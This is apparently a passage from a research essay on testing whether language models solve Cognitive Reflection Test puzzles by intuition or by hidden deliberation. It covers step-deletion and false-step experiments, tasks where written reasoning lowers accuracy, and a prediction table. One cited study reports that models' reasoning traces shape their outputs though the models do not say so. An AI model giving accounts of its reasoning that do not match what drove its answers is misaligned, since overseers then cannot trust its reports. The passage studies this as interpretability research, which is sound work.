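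Researchers can also replace a step instead of deleting it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports on steps that had seemed unnecessary when models regenerated their answers. Replacing these steps with text of the same length from another problem lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, well within chance. Replacing other steps lowered it by about 2 points, so the answers often didn't depend on any single step. PrOntoQA was again an exception, where accuracy fell by 8.8 points, perhaps because each step depends closely on the one before.

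If researchers can remove the whole chain without changing the answer, the model probably had the right intuition and added an explanation. Removing one step shows much less, since the model may have written the same result elsewhere or may be able to recalculate it.

The most useful version for the CRT would cut a worked solution after every sentence and ask the model for the ball's price. If the model answers 5 cents before writing anything, it didn't need the steps. If it first answers 10 cents and changes to 5 after writing the equation, the steps corrected its intuition. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) describes a similar method that distinguishes between a model with no confident answer, one that is confident of a different answer, and one that has reached its final answer. But it leaves out questions that the model gets right without any steps. A study of the CRT would have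 to keep those, because they are the clearest cases of intuition followed by an explanation.

The opposite test is to add a false step. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting hints into the thinking blocks of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models, then checking whether an expected element disappears from their answers. A researcher could insert "so the ball costs 10 cents" into a solution and see whether the model accepts it. Researchers could also repeat these tests as a model is trained. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) tests fine-tuned models by cutting their chains of thought, rewording them and using filler text, and scores each chain separately.

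### Tasks on which thinking does harm

People do worse at some tasks when they put their thoughts into words. A model that deliberates by default might also do worse at them, so low accuracy on these tasks could be a sign of deliberation even if the model's reasoning is hidden.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tried six such tasks in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*. In one, artificial grammar learning, they generated strings of letters from a hidden set of rules, showed a model 15 of them, and asked whether a new string followed the same rules. People can often tell but can't explain how, and they do worse when asked to explain. The test had 4,400 problems from 100 sets of rules, and guessing would be right half the time.

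| | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before it answers, scored 57.7% on 440 of the problems, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% when it answered directly. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o for comparison because they couldn't switch off o1-preview's reasoning, so other differences between the two models may have contributed to the gap. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a similar but weaker result, in which GPT-4o generally learned artificial grammars better than the reasoning model o3-mini.

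Written reasoning also hurt performance on two of the other tasks. It made all six vision models tested worse at recognising a face they had just seen. When models had to learn labels that mostly followed a simple rule but had exceptions, they needed up to 331% more rounds if they reasoned in writing. Liu and colleagues suggest that language is poor at describing faces, and that explaining encourages a search for simple rules.

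Reasoning did not consistently hurt performance on the other three tasks. It generally helped models detect logical contradictions and choose between options with many features, and made little difference on a task about tilting glasses of water. Liu and colleagues explain this by differences between models and people. A model encodes more formal logic than most participants know and can keep a long list of features in its input, but it has no experience of moving a glass.

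A researcher could use the grammar task as a test by giving the model the bare question, then repeating it with an instruction to answer immediately. The instruction should raise the model's score if it reasons by default and reasoning hurts its performance, but should make little difference if it already answers by intuition.

A model without this pattern may still be deliberating. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about equally well with and without written reasoning, so a researcher couldn't tell from its score which it had used. The researcher should therefore first ask the model to write out steps and confirm that doing so lowers its score. Whether a model reasons without being asked can also depend on the task. ChatGPT wrote out steps for maths but not for joining the last letters of words, so it might well have judged strings of letters immediately while still reasoning through bat-and-ball problems.

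Deliberation can also harm performance on tasks that don't involve grammars or faces. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models often failed after long deliberation on questions about what other people believe. Limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the problem, so the deliberation itself was probably partly responsible, though harder questions could also have caused both the long deliberation and the failures.

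### What each explanation predicts

OpenAI has retired the GPT-3.5 models, including text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT-3.5. An asterisk in the table marks tests that Hagendorff and colleagues didn't run on these models and that are now impossible. The last column gives examples of models on which researchers have run each test or a similar one, mostly with tasks other than the CRT.

| Test | Default reasoning | Improved intuition | Exposure | Run on |
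|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid explanations | Large drop in accuracy | Little change | Little change on familiar puzzles | ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 |
| Write the start of the answer* | Large drop | Little change | Little change on familiar puzzles | Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen |
| Compare probabilities of the right answer and the error* | No shift, but more openings that start a step | Shift to the right answer on many types of puzzle | Shift only on familiar types | 41 open models, on false beliefs |
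| Add dependent steps* | Direct answers fail early | Direct answers last for more steps than before | Sudden drop outside the familiar pattern | Anthropic models, on sums |
| Compare training stages* | Accuracy rises with the share of written steps | Direct answers improve | Direct answers improve once training includes similar puzzles | Gemma 4, base and final versions only |
| Retrain without worked steps* | Steps and accuracy both fall | Accuracy mostly stays | Accuracy stays unless similar puzzles go too | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning only |
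| Cut or damage the steps* | Answer changes | Answer stays | Answer stays on familiar puzzles | Anthropic models, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-Coder, Gemma 2 |
| Use tasks on which thinking does harm* | Better when told to answer at once | No gain from that instruction | No clear prediction | GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3 and others |

When all the puzzles are familiar, better intuition and earlier exposure to them would produce almost the same results. Every test should therefore also include altered puzzles on which the usual rule gives a wrong answer.

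A new study could run almost all of these tests on one open model with published training stages, such as Olmo 3, using the same CRT puzzles throughout. Outsiders could never compare GPT-3.5's training stages or retrain it, because OpenAI didn't release the weights or the data. Tests on an open model can show what a certain kind of training does, but not whether OpenAI trained ChatGPT that way.
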